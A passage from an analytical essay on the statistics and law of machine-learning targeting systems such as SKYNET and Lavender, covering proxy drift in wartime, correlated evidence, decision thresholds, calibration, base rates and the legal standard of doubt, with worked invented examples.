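Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief, scored highest among selectors that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. His movements may well have been recorded correctly, but his job could explain them. Couriers carry messages between hidden leaders and the outside world, and a reporter who covers those leaders goes to meet the couriers. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed Zaidan a cassette of bin Laden's voice. In August 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to collect Zaidan's questions for a documentary. Zaidan interviewed Taliban fighters, officials and other journalists for the film, which he released in December 2011, six months before the date on the slides.

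SKYNET's analysts put "PROB", apparently short for "probably", in front of his name, so they weren't certain whose phone it was. They listed him as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and he denies belonging to either. They also wrote on the slide that he "works for Al Jazeera", which could innocently explain his travel, but they still used him to demonstrate what the system could find.

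Peter Bergen, a journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, objected that by this standard any reporter who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be a suspect. The Committee to Protect Journalists also objected, in *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015), to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. Zaidan told The Intercept, in *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), that Faisalabad and Lahore, two cities on the route, have millions of residents and that the agency was watching all of them.

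His high score had some value as intelligence. Anyone hunting for couriers had an obvious reason to watch a man they visited, and bin Laden worried in a letter of May 2010 that someone might be monitoring journalists on their way to meet him, "especially Ahmad Zaydan". Travel and contacts can be decent evidence that a person meets members of al-Qaeda, but they are much weaker evidence that he is one. A force that only wants to know whom to follow can tolerate the difference, though press-freedom groups would object even to following a journalist. The difference is decisive for a target list, as Zaidan understood when he said, "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you."

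The sources for the Lavender investigation said that the system flagged militants' relatives because they communicated in similar ways. A fighter's brother may call him, visit him and belong to the same family chat group, whatever he thinks of the war. The journalist Gareth Porter, quoted in Geographical Imaginations, wrote that American analysts in Afghanistan mapped suspects' contacts by counting calls and visits, but that their maps couldn't distinguish one kind of relationship from another.

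### What war does to a proxy

Frequent changes of address may be a sign of membership when there is little fighting, but war forces civilians to move too. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Over the following months, almost the whole population of Gaza had to leave home. People also lost their phones or lent them to relatives. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one of the intelligence sources said, adding that no automatic system could fully keep track of which number belonged to whom.

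Suppose that in peacetime 30 per cent of fighters and 3 per cent of civilians move house within six months. A move is then ten times as common among fighters, and a model trained on those months will multiply the odds of membership by ten for anyone who has moved. After an evacuation order, 90 per cent of both groups have moved, so a move is no longer evidence of membership, but the model will keep multiplying the odds by ten until somebody retrains it. If 2 per cent of the population are fighters, the model will give a 17 per cent probability of membership to someone about whom the force knows only that he has moved, when the correct figure is 2 per cent.

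The model also counts movement as a sign of membership, so it now ranks the few people who stayed behind below otherwise identical people who left. Those who stayed may include fighters ordered to hold their positions. Raising the threshold shortens the list but does not correct the ranking.

A force may update its model, but retraining requires new examples of fighters and civilians. These are hardest to confirm in the first weeks of fighting, just when the old proxies are failing. According to the sources, the Israeli army also relied on Lavender most during those weeks.

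### The earlier dispute over signature strikes

Lawyers had already argued over whether behaviour can make a stranger a lawful target. In early 2008 the Bush administration relaxed its rules for attacks in Pakistan's tribal areas, so American operators no longer had to confirm a suspected leader's identity. They could strike, for instance, a convoy with the characteristics of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. Attacks on unidentified people for their pattern of behaviour became known as signature strikes. The government didn't publish the patterns, and ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* could offer only vague examples, mostly from anonymous officials.

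Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, examined these strikes under international law. He asks two things of any signature. Does the behaviour, if it really occurred, make someone a lawful target? And did the attacker have enough evidence that it occurred? A strike is lawful only if both answers are yes. The UCLA International Institute (2013) reported how he applied the test in a lecture based on the article:

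| Signature | Heller's assessment |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Adequate, but merely carrying a weapon is not, since nearly all men in Yemen do |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Adequate, but a mainly civilian compound is a target only during military use |
| Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | Inadequate |
| "Consorting" with known militants | Inadequate |
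| Travelling by truck in a group of armed men in territory al-Qaeda controls | Inadequate |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | Depends on the act: guiding fighters or supplying ammunition in battle is adequate, while financing them or giving them food and lodging is not |

In the lecture, Heller said the three signatures were inadequate because of a lack of evidence. In the article's abstract, he also distinguishes signatures that are unlawful in themselves from those that require evidence the United States probably didn't have. He wasn't condemning the whole practice. In *Kevin Jon Heller on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, Wittes (2012) made the same point about an earlier draft.

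Sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant looks very much like "consorting", and changing SIM cards isn't remotely like anything the table lists as adequate. A defender of target-nominating classifiers can reasonably reply that the force treats a SIM change as evidence of membership of an armed group's fighting forces, not as grounds for attack in itself. Membership of that kind can make someone a lawful target.

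If so, the next question is how good the evidence is, and Heller is sceptical about that too. He said that confirming a stranger belongs to an armed group takes time, intercepted communications and human sources, and that forces seldom make this effort for low-ranking suspects. The Israeli officers say they needed Lavender for those suspects. Human Rights Watch adds that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian, while a suspicion score can create the opposite presumption from behaviour that is neither illegal nor threatening.

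Counting the dead as combatants too readily can make signatures look more accurate than they are, just as loose labels can for a classifier. Heller's *Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence cleared them after their deaths.

### Adding weak signs together

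Classifiers weigh many signs at once, so a single overnight trip does not get a man nominated. Their defenders say that signs that are weak alone can be strong in combination. Sariel's book states, "The more information, and the more variety, the better." This is often true, and one can calculate when it is.

The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, which is the share of members who show it divided by the share of non-members who do. Multiplying the odds that someone is a member by this ratio gives the new odds. If several signs are independent, their ratios multiply as well:

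odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

In a hypothetical city of 10,000 adults, 100 belong to an armed group, so the odds that a random adult is a member are 1 to 99. The force uses three signs of membership: connecting to many different cells, spending nights away from home, and calling a local number on arrival in another city. Half of the members show each sign, as do 5 per cent of everyone else, so each sign is 10 times as common among members. One sign raises the odds to 10 to 99, a 9 per cent chance of membership. If the signs are independent, all three together raise the odds to 1,000 to 99, a 91 per cent chance.

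Independence here means that a non-member who spends nights away from home is no more likely than other non-members to connect to many cells, and that the same holds among members. These signs are plainly not independent, since anyone who works on the road will show all three. Suppose that the 5 per cent of non-members are lorry drivers, traders and reporters who show all three signs, and that the group's 50 couriers do too.

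| | Members with all three signs | Non-members with all three signs | Chance that someone with all three is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs are independent | about 12 | about 1 | 91% |
| All three signs come from working on the road | 50 | 495 | 9% |

Each sign is as common as before, but once the force has seen one, the other two add no information, because all three are evidence of the same thing, that the person works on the road. Most real sets of signs fall between the two rows.

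Adding a different type of sign may not help if it has the same cause as the others. Zaidan's job involved both travel and contact with suspects. For the fighter's brother, the calls, the shared address and the chat group all come from being family. Evidence with a separate origin does help. If an informant who knows nothing of the phone data also points to one of the people on the road, and his word has a ratio of 10 too, the odds rise to 100 to 99, or about even.

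Software can avoid part of this mistake. SKYNET's stronger model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees instead of multiplying ratios. It can learn that the three signs usually appear together if its non-targets include enough lorry drivers and reporters. SKYNET's random draw would have supplied very few reporters. If 500 of the 55 million selectors belonged to reporters who cover militants, the draw would include about one. A human reviewer has no such protection and can easily mistake three related facts in a file for three separate pieces of evidence.

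### Testing the features

A red team can find out much of this by scoring known civilians whose lives resemble the profile: reporters, medics, aid workers and long-distance drivers. It has to establish that they are civilians using evidence other than their phone records, such as employment papers or personal acquaintance. It should also report results separately for each occupation, because otherwise good results for several hundred drivers will hide a problem with reporters.

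If 15 of 300 reporters and aid workers score above the threshold, the features reflect occupation. If none do, the result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, which is 125 times the best false alarm rate that SKYNET's analysts reported. The test also creates a danger by giving an intelligence agency a list of reporters and aid workers. Using volunteers' phone records or invented ones would be safer, and the team should keep either kind out of the operational database.

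Another test is to remove one feature at a time, retrain the model and see whose ranking changes. In the village example, ranking people by trips alone puts the taxi driver first, while ranking them by calls alone puts the fighter's brother first. Neither man is a member, so the test shows what kind of innocent person ranks highly because of each feature. But removing a single feature can make a model look more robust than it is. If the team deletes overnight trips, the count of cells still provides nearly the same information, so the list barely changes. The team therefore has to remove features that share a cause as a block, for example everything that depends on travel, and then everything that depends on family contact.

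The team can test whether war has made a proxy less reliable by comparing the same people's scores before and after displacement. It needs people whose status it has confirmed without phone data, and it must first check that each of them still has the same phone. Suppose 2 of 1,000 civilians scored above the threshold in the last month of peace and 60 do after an evacuation. None of them has joined an armed group, so the increase comes from their displacement. The team should also rescore known fighters. If their scores have risen less than the civilians', the features separate the two groups less well than before, and raising the threshold won't fix that.

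The team would have to repeat the comparison as people keep moving. According to the sources, the Israeli army finished its manual check of Lavender's nominations about two weeks into the war, roughly a week after the evacuation order for northern Gaza. Even if the check was sound, it couldn't show how well the same features would work on people who had since moved several times and changed phones.

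## Decision thresholds: the score at which a person is nominated

Labels and features determine how a classifier ranks people, but not how far down the ranking a force should go. In the village example, a threshold of 90 lists only the courier, who is a member. At 80 the list also includes the taxi driver. At 40 it has six names and now includes F, the fighter who rarely carries a phone, but three of the six aren't members. The model and the phone records stay the same, and only the threshold, which people have to choose, changes.

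Raising the threshold gives fewer false matches but more missed ones, as Andersin (2025) explains for facial recognition in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*. The same is true of scores based on phone records. In the village, the list with no false positives misses two of the three members.

### The costs behind a cut-off

Decision theory has a standard rule for making this trade when scores are calibrated. Let p be the chance that a person is a member, C_FP the cost of a wrongful nomination and C_FN the cost of a miss. Nominating him has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since it is a mistake only if he isn't a member. Leaving him off the list has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The force should nominate him when the first cost is no greater than the second:

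(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful nomination is relative to a miss. If a wrongful nomination is as bad as nine misses, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If it is as bad as three misses, the threshold is 0.75, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. The ratio climbs steeply as the threshold approaches 1, so a threshold of 0.99 implies that one wrongful nomination is as bad as 99 misses.

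The rule can also be used to work out, from a chosen threshold, how bad a wrongful nomination would have to be relative to a miss. A threshold of 0.75 is right only if one wrongful nomination is as bad as three misses. An officer who picks 0.75 because it gives a list of convenient length, without considering how bad each error is, should still be able to defend that ratio.

The harm from a wrongful nomination depends on what happens next. Suppose a wrongful attack is as bad as missing nine real members, and reviewers reject nine in ten wrongful nominations and no real members. A wrongful nomination is then as bad as 0.9 misses on average, and the threshold can be as low as 0.9 / 1.9, or 47 per cent, if we ignore the reviewers' time. If the reviewers check only that the target is male, they catch none of the wrongly nominated men, and the threshold has to be 90 per cent. According to the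 officers whose testimony the AI Incident Database reproduces, the army used Lavender's lists only as an auxiliary aid until about two weeks into the war, and then let officers adopt them automatically. A threshold that was reasonable before that change would have been much too low afterwards.

The harm from a system's errors also depends on when and where a force attacks. Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, gives an invented example in the *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025) on Articles of War, a legal blog based at West Point. A drone identifies armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He suggests flying it at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it 500 feet away from schools. The drone would make the same errors, but they would do less harm. Attacking at night does more harm when a force bombs people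 at home. The Lavender sources said the army usually attacked at night, when whole families were in the house.

### Whether a score of 90 means 90 per cent

The cost rule needs probabilities, and a classifier's scores may not be probabilities even if they rank people perfectly. The officers described Lavender's ratings as likelihoods, but nothing public shows that anyone tested whether 90 per cent of the people rated 90 were militants. If only 75 per cent were, a force that set the threshold at 90 would believe it was treating one wrongful nomination as equal to nine missed militants, when it was actually treating it as equal to three.

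Loose labels can hide this problem from testers. In the imaginary town, people who took calls at night and set off at once scored 0.80 because analysts had labelled 80 per cent of them as members. The score was perfectly calibrated to that label, but only 20 per cent of these people were fighters. With a threshold of 0.75, the system would nominate them all, which would make sense only if a wrongful nomination was at most a quarter as bad as missing a fighter.

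Calibration can also fail over time, as in the example of the evacuation order. A force with a fresh sample of people whose status it knows can correct the scores without retraining the system. If 75 per cent of those who score 90 turn out to be members, it treats a 90 as 75 from then on. The correction does not change the ranking, so reporters who wrongly outrank fighters will still outrank them. The corrected scores may also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. For example, 90 per cent of people with a corrected score of 90 could be members, even though hardly any of the reporters with that score are.

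### The average and the last names on the list

Officers usually hear one accuracy figure for a whole list, but to set a threshold they need the precision among names with scores nearest that threshold. The next example is invented, except for the total of 37,000, which is Lavender's reported peak.

| Group, from highest scores to lowest | People | Precision of the group | Wrong names | Precision of the list so far |
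|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scorers | 20,000 | 96% | 800 | 96% |
| Next | 10,000 | 88% | 1,200 | 93% |
| Last group above the threshold | 7,000 | 75% | 1,750 | 90% |
| Extra names if the threshold falls | 10,000 | 55% | 4,500 | 82% |

The list of 37,000 names is about 90 per cent correct, but one in four of the last 7,000, the third group, is wrong. If a commander considers a wrongful nomination as bad as nine misses, only the first group meets his standard, though the average could lead him to think the whole list does. Nominating the second group means treating a wrongful nomination as about as bad as seven misses, and nominating the third means treating it as only as bad as three.

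If the force lowers the threshold and adds 10,000 people who each have a 55 per cent chance of being correctly identified, the list grows by 27 per cent and the number of wrong names more than doubles, from 3,750 to 8,250. The list's average accuracy falls by only about seven points, which can make the change look tolerable. Adding this group implies that the force considers a wrongful nomination only slightly worse than missing a real target.

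### Days without enough targets

A senior officer, identified only as B., told +972 and Local Call that on days when no target was rated high enough to authorise a strike, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He described constant pressure from people who shouted "Bring us more targets". He said the number of people on the list "changed all the time", depending on where the threshold was set. Elliott writes that, according to the newspapers' sources, Unit 8200 changed the system's search parameters in the first weeks of the war to include more people.

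The account of slow days comes from one anonymous officer, and it conflicts with the military's claim that Lavender is only a database, since a database would have no score at which to authorise a strike. There is better evidence that a threshold exists, because the head of Unit 8200's data science centre mentioned one for a similar tool in his 2023 lecture.

If B. is right, the 90 per cent accuracy that the sources reported applied, at best, to the threshold in use when the army drew its sample. People whom a lower threshold adds could not have been in that sample. Their scores, which measure similarity to known militants, are also the lowest on the new list. If people with higher scores are more likely to be militants, a smaller share of the added people will be militants than of those already on the list.

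In the invented example, a random sample of 400 names from the original list would contain about 40 errors. The force would have to sample the extra 10,000 names separately to learn their error rate, and 100 of those files would contain about 45 errors. A sample from the whole enlarged list would mix them with the highest scorers and show 82 per cent of nominations to be correct. Even sorting the original 400 files by score would have given some warning, because about 76 would belong to the last group and 19 of those would be wrong.

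A shortage of targets can justify a lower threshold only when the current one is above the lowest probability the force can defend. Suppose a force has set that minimum at 75 per cent, but its analysts have time for only the top 100 files each day and usually stop at around 92 per cent. If they finish early, they can continue down to 75 per cent without accepting a worse ratio of harms than the force has already agreed to. A slow day doesn't justify going below 75 per cent, because the harm of killing a civilian and the harm of missing a fighter don't depend on how many names are left. It is unclear from B.'s account whether the Israeli army had such a lower limit.

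### How much doubt the law allows

Under Article 50(1) of the 1977 treaty Additional Protocol I, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets aren't civilians. The United States and Israel are not among the 177 states that have ratified the protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether the rule on doubt binds every state as customary law.

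If the score is calibrated, someone who scores 75 has one chance in four of not being a member, and the protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is acceptable. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reviewed the drafting record and found that the delegates had left the matter unsettled. They conclude that some doubt must be permissible, since states have always attacked despite it, and that the amount depends on the circumstances. The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and adds that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States adopted a stricter standard in 2013, as policy rather than law, requiring "near certainty" about the target in counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

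In July 2023, the US Defense Department revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. The manual had previously denied that any presumption of civilian status existed, on the ground that one would demand "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war". Krass, then the department's General Counsel, described the new presumption as a legal duty in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), and said that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

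The change drew opposite objections. Nasu and Watts, who teach law at West Point, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the treaty's rule applies only when there are mixed signs about a person, whereas the new text makes soldiers start by treating everyone as a civilian. Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, thinks the text may demand too little. In his post for the same series, he notes that a presumption is of little use unless people know what it takes to rebut it. The manual requires a "good faith" belief, which describes the commander's honesty rather than the quality of his information.

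It is uncertain how firmly American forces will apply the new wording. In *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses Defense Secretary Hegseth of deliberately weakening civilian protections, in part by replacing the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among military lawyers preparing for large-scale war, who want to prevent readings of the law that they think would restrict commanders too much.

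### Whether doubt can be a number

Many lawyers reject the idea of a fixed threshold. The 2023 DoD manual says the law requires no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". In a later post in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, Van Coller calls a "static, quantifiable threshold" unrealistic because information in war is so often poor. Schmitt and Schauss deliberately name no figure.

The legal scholar Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss summarise, raises a different objection. He would allow an attack only if the evidence that someone is a lawful target clearly outweighs the evidence that he isn't, and if that evidence is also substantial enough to support a belief. A probability can show whether the first condition is met, but not the second. In the imaginary town, everyone who regularly called a known fighter scored 90, including eight people who weren't fighters. Their scores came from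 one fact about their phones, and nobody had looked into anything else about them. An informant's report, an intercepted order and a photograph might also add up to 90 per cent, but they would be evidence about one particular man.

Corn, by contrast, has proposed a rising scale of standards borrowed from American law on searches. Reasonable suspicion would be enough for obvious military targets, while targeting a civilian for taking part in the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that participation is more likely than not. Cox, a former military lawyer quoted by Van Coller, says it would be inconceivable to tell soldiers to presume, when in doubt, that a target is a civilian without being able to tell them how certain they must be to overcome that presumption.

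A force that uses a classifier has to choose a number, because the software can't produce a list without a threshold. The lawyers who reject a number mostly object to a single standard for every attack, which is what a threshold for a whole population sets. By their reasoning, a score can be used at most to decide whose file an analyst opens. The Red Cross study of customary law, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, similarly states that "[o]ne cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious."

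### Whether the law permits a cost ratio

Schmitt and Schauss come close to the cost rule themselves. They hold that an attack is lawful when the value of its desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it. The probability of achieving the effect combines the chance of having identified the target correctly, the chance of killing him and the strength of the link between his death and the wider aim. The probability of harm combines the chance of having misidentified him with the chance of killing him. He is usually just as likely to die whoever he is, so that factor cancels out. If p is the chance of correct identification, H the harm of killing a civilian and V the military value of the effect (adjusted for the link), what remains is:

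V × p > H × (1 − p), so p > H / (H + V)

This is the cost rule, except that it counts the gain from hitting a real target instead of the loss from missing one. Schmitt and Schauss defend the comparison by citing the rule of proportionality, under which commanders already weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. The Norwegian manual likewise weighs doubt against the consequences of not attacking, and the 2023 American text lists the risk to civilians from a mistake and the expected military advantage among the relevant circumstances. But Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formulas mechanically, since nobody can quantify the value of an effect exactly.

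The objection is that proportionality concerns harm to bystanders, while the ban on attacking civilians applies however great the military advantage. Someone who sets a threshold of 0.75 for attack accepts in advance that about a quarter of the people just above it will be the wrong ones. A defender can answer that any standard short of certainty has this result, and that the law doesn't require certainty. That answer is good for a commander who makes an honest mistake about one man after checking what he could, but weaker for a force that expects thousands of mistakes and could find many of them by reading the files.

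The formula also has no lower limit. If missing a fighter were nine times as bad as killing a civilian, it would permit attacks on people with a 10 per cent chance of being fighters. Haque's requirement that the evidence clearly favour the person being a lawful target would rule this out, however the two errors were weighed. He also holds that killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill, which raises the threshold. The formula is therefore easiest to defend as a way of deciding which files to open. If a force uses it to decide whom to attack, the force also needs a minimum probability that the formula can't lower and an individual assessment of each person above that minimum.

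Haque agrees with Schmitt and Schauss that less valuable targets require more certainty. If disrupting the enemy's command is worth as much as the harm of killing a civilian, the formula gives a threshold of 50 per cent. If killing a foot soldier is worth a ninth as much, the threshold is 90 per cent. The Lavender sources described the opposite practice, in which junior targets were checked less. One said it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander, but that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". Another, surprised at orders to bomb a house to kill a low-ranking soldier, called such people "garbage targets".

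### What a red team should ask

To test whether the score is calibrated, the team can take 100 people who score about 90 and establish whether each is a member without using the model's own features. If only 75 are members, the 15-point gap is too large to be explained by chance alone, which could move the figure by eight or nine points either way. The team should sample people from just above the current threshold as well as from the top of the list, and the reviewers should apply the legal definition of a member rather than the one in the training data.

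The team should then use the corrected probability at the threshold to work out the ratio of harms it implies, and put that to the commander in a plain sentence: "This list is right if killing one civilian is as bad as leaving three fighters alone." If he rejects the sentence, the threshold is wrong. If he accepts it, the team can ask whether he would accept it for a clerk as well as for a rocket commander, and what the reviewers do that reduces the harm from a mistake.

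Moving the threshold can be justified if a miss or a wrongful nomination has become more or less harmful, or if new test results show that the scores have drifted. Warning of an imminent attack makes a miss more harmful. A decision to strike people in their homes makes a wrongful nomination more harmful, and more careful review makes it less so. A demand for more targets doesn't justify a change. A commander can give valid reasons before he sees how many names a new threshold would add, so the team should ask him to write them down then.

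Finally, does the force record each change to the threshold? A useful entry gives the old and new thresholds, the time, the reason, the person who approved the change, the number of people added and the precision measured on a sample of only those people. In the village, lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 on a slow day would nominate E, the student, who scores 52. He has made no new journeys or calls since the day before, so without the entry an investigator would later find nothing in his file to explain why he had become a target.

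## Accepted error rates: what the percentages mean in people

A force that sets a threshold accepts that some of the people above it will be the wrong ones. Its officers usually hear this error as a percentage, such as SKYNET's false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent or Lavender's reported error of 10 per cent. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of the people who should not be flagged and the second is a share of everyone flagged. Although SKYNET's figure is much lower, its list at that setting would have been almost entirely wrong, while Lavender's, if the reports are right, was mostly correct.

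### Two error rates from one table

Suppose a classifier scans a city of 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are fighters. It nominates 900 of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Nominated | Not nominated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The second row shows that the system wrongly nominates 990 of 99,000 non-fighters, a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The first column shows that the same 990 people make up 52 per cent of the 1,890 nominations. An officer who hears "1 per cent false positives" and concludes that one name in a hundred on his list is wrong has underestimated the errors by a factor of about fifty.

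The base rate links the two figures. A nomination is itself a sign of membership, with a likelihood ratio in this city of 90 per cent over 1 per cent, or 90. It changes the odds as any other sign does:

odds that a nomination is correct = odds that a random adult is a target × (1 − miss rate) / false positive rate

In this city the starting odds that an adult is a fighter are 1 to 99, so the odds that a nomination is correct are 90 to 99, and precision is 48 per cent. The same classifier's precision would be 91 per cent if one adult in ten were a fighter, and 8 per cent if one in a thousand were.

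Courts face the same problem. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, where the base rate of violent reoffending was 17.3 per cent, 47 per cent of the tool's high-risk predictions were correct. With a base rate of 2 per cent, the figure would be 8 per cent. This projection assumes that the tool would distinguish violent reoffenders from other defendants equally well elsewhere, but it shows that precision can fall sharply without the tool getting any worse.

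### SKYNET's rates over 55 million phones

In the slides that The Intercept published, SKYNET's false alarm rate at a 50 per cent miss rate was 0.18 per cent, or 0.008 per cent with the extra training examples from intelligence reports. Nobody outside the agency knows how many of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers, so the table assumes 100.

| | At 0.18 per cent | At 0.008 per cent |
|---|---|---|
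| False alarms | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Couriers found | 50 | 50 |
| Precision | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Couriers needed for half the list to be right | about 198,000 | about 8,800 |

The analysts correctly called these "very low false alarm rates", but the better model would still produce 88 wrong names for every courier. Half of its list would be correct only if al-Qaeda's leaders had thousands of couriers.

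These lists assume that the agency put forward everyone above that setting, but the slides contain no evidence that it did. The analysts looked at the top 500 and the top 100 scorers instead. The top 500 make up about a ninth of the better model's list, so they can't include more couriers than the full list does. If the full list has 50 couriers, at most 10 per cent of the top 500 are couriers.

### What a test on seven couriers can show

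To measure the miss rate, the analysts trained the model on six of the seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers, scored the seventh, and repeated this until they had held out each pair once. This is a standard method when examples are scarce. But a test on seven couriers can miss three (43 per cent) or four (57 per cent), not exactly half, so the 50 per cent miss rate is interpolated between those two results. In effect, the threshold is the middle courier's score, and the false alarm rate is the share of random phones that score higher. If that courier had spent the month at home, the analysts might have reported a very different false alarm rate.

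The test results also rest on small counts, so the true rates are uncertain. Finding four couriers out of seven is compatible with a true success rate of about 18 to 90 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent represents only eight phones out of 100,000 random selectors. At the same confidence level, the model might raise about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms among the 55 million.

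In his harshest criticism, Patrick Ball, the human rights statistician, told Ars Technica in 2016 that the agency's assessment was "completely bullshit" if it had tested the model on its training records, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?*. The analysts say they held out each pair, so this criticism seems not to apply to the couriers. It could still apply in part if one courier carried two of the phones, because the analysts would have trained the model on one and tested it on the other. It's also unclear whether they used the same random selectors for training and testing. If they did, the model had already been trained to give those phones low scores, and the rate for the rest of Pakistan would be higher.

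Ball told SC Magazine more mildly that the validation was inadequate. That criticism is fair however the analysts handled the random selectors, because all seven pairs belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The test could show that the model recognised couriers like those it was trained on, but not that it would recognise couriers from another network. Jim Treinen of ProtectWise told the magazine that such a small training set could make the agency too optimistic.

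The analysts' other evidence was that the agency had already tasked 21 of the top 500 selectors for surveillance, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. They wrote that this led them to believe they were "on the right track". If they calculated the 0.64 from all 55 million selectors, the agency had tasked about 70,000 of them. Even if every one of 100 couriers were among those, only about one tasked selector in 700 would be a courier's. The 21 matches are therefore good evidence that the model finds the sort of people the agency watches, but weak evidence that it finds couriers.

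Some of the 21 may have come from the training data, because the numbers the analysts added from reports about couriers are the kind an agency tasks. The slides don't show whether the analysts removed those numbers before counting.

The analysts also defined success so broadly that few results could count as failures. They treated a tasked selector near the top of the ranking as confirmation of the model, and untasked ones with "interesting travel patterns" as discoveries. To learn how often the model was wrong, they would have had to investigate a random sample of the other 479.

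### Whether SKYNET's errors killed people

Ars Technica suggested that the agency could use SKYNET to choose targets for drone strikes, Nextgov reported. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian by questioning whether and how officials had used the program's output for targeting. The Just Security article adds that officials probably did not rely on SKYNET alone, and that such analysis was more likely one source among several.

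SKYNET's false alarms probably did not kill thousands of people. The United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 on, too few to have attacked each of 99,000 people separately, or even each of 4,400.

But the reply is about how the agency used the list, which doesn't make the list more accurate. With a precision of 1.1 per cent, the list can save time for investigators who are deciding whose phone to examine next. It is much less useful for confirming that someone is a courier. If an informant who is ten times as likely to name a courier as to name someone who isn't one names a man on the list, the chance that he is a courier rises only to about 10 per cent. An officer who believes that the list is 99.992 per cent accurate will think the man is almost certainly a courier.

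### Lavender's 3,700 people

The officers' testimony in the AI Incident Database suggests that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on its list, which would mean it wrongly marked 3,700 people. That is a false positive rate of about 0.16 per cent among 2.3 million residents, close to the 0.18 per cent of SKYNET's first model.

The difference between the two lists comes mainly from the number of targets. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* (2025) describes a classified Israeli list of 47,653 people in Gaza whom military intelligence considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sources told the reporters that the list draws on the groups' own documents, which the reporters could not verify. If the list is roughly right, about one resident in 48 was a militant, whereas in the SKYNET example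 one selector in 550,000 belongs to a courier.

| | SKYNET's first model | Lavender, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 55 million selectors | 2.3 million people |
| Real targets | 100 (assumed) | 47,653 (Israeli list) |
| Correct nominations | 50 | 33,300 |
| Wrong nominations | 99,000 | 3,700 |
| False positive rate | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| Precision | 0.05% | 90% |

If each system kept its miss rate and false positive rate but scanned the other's population, SKYNET's first model would nominate about 23,800 militants and 4,100 other people in Gaza, a precision of 85 per cent. In Pakistan, Lavender would nominate 70 of the 100 couriers and about 90,000 other people, a precision of less than 0.1 per cent. Real systems wouldn't keep the same rates after such a move, but the exercise shows that little of the gap in precision depends on the software, so Lavender's 90 per cent doesn't make it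 a much better classifier than SKYNET.

The false positive rate also depends on whom the force counts as scanned. Including people the system would never have nominated lowers the rate without reducing the number of people wrongly named. Gaza's 2.3 million residents include infants, who were never likely to resemble a fighter. If about a quarter of the residents are adult men, 3,700 wrong names amount to 0.7 per cent of the men who aren't militants, or about one in 140.

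No public source shows how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, so 3,700 is not a count of deaths. According to the classified database, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 militants by May 2025, fewer than a fifth of those on its list, so most of the militants Lavender correctly marked must have survived until then. But an attack on a wrongly marked man at home could also kill his family. The officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If the man was not a militant, everyone in the house was a civilian and there was no military gain to weigh against their deaths. A strike that killed him and five relatives would count as one mistake in the error rate.

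### What the 90 per cent check measured

The 10 per cent figure comes from a manual check in which the army tested several hundred randomly chosen nominations for "affiliation with Hamas". If the sample had 400 names, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or 2,600 to 4,800 wrong names on a list of 37,000.

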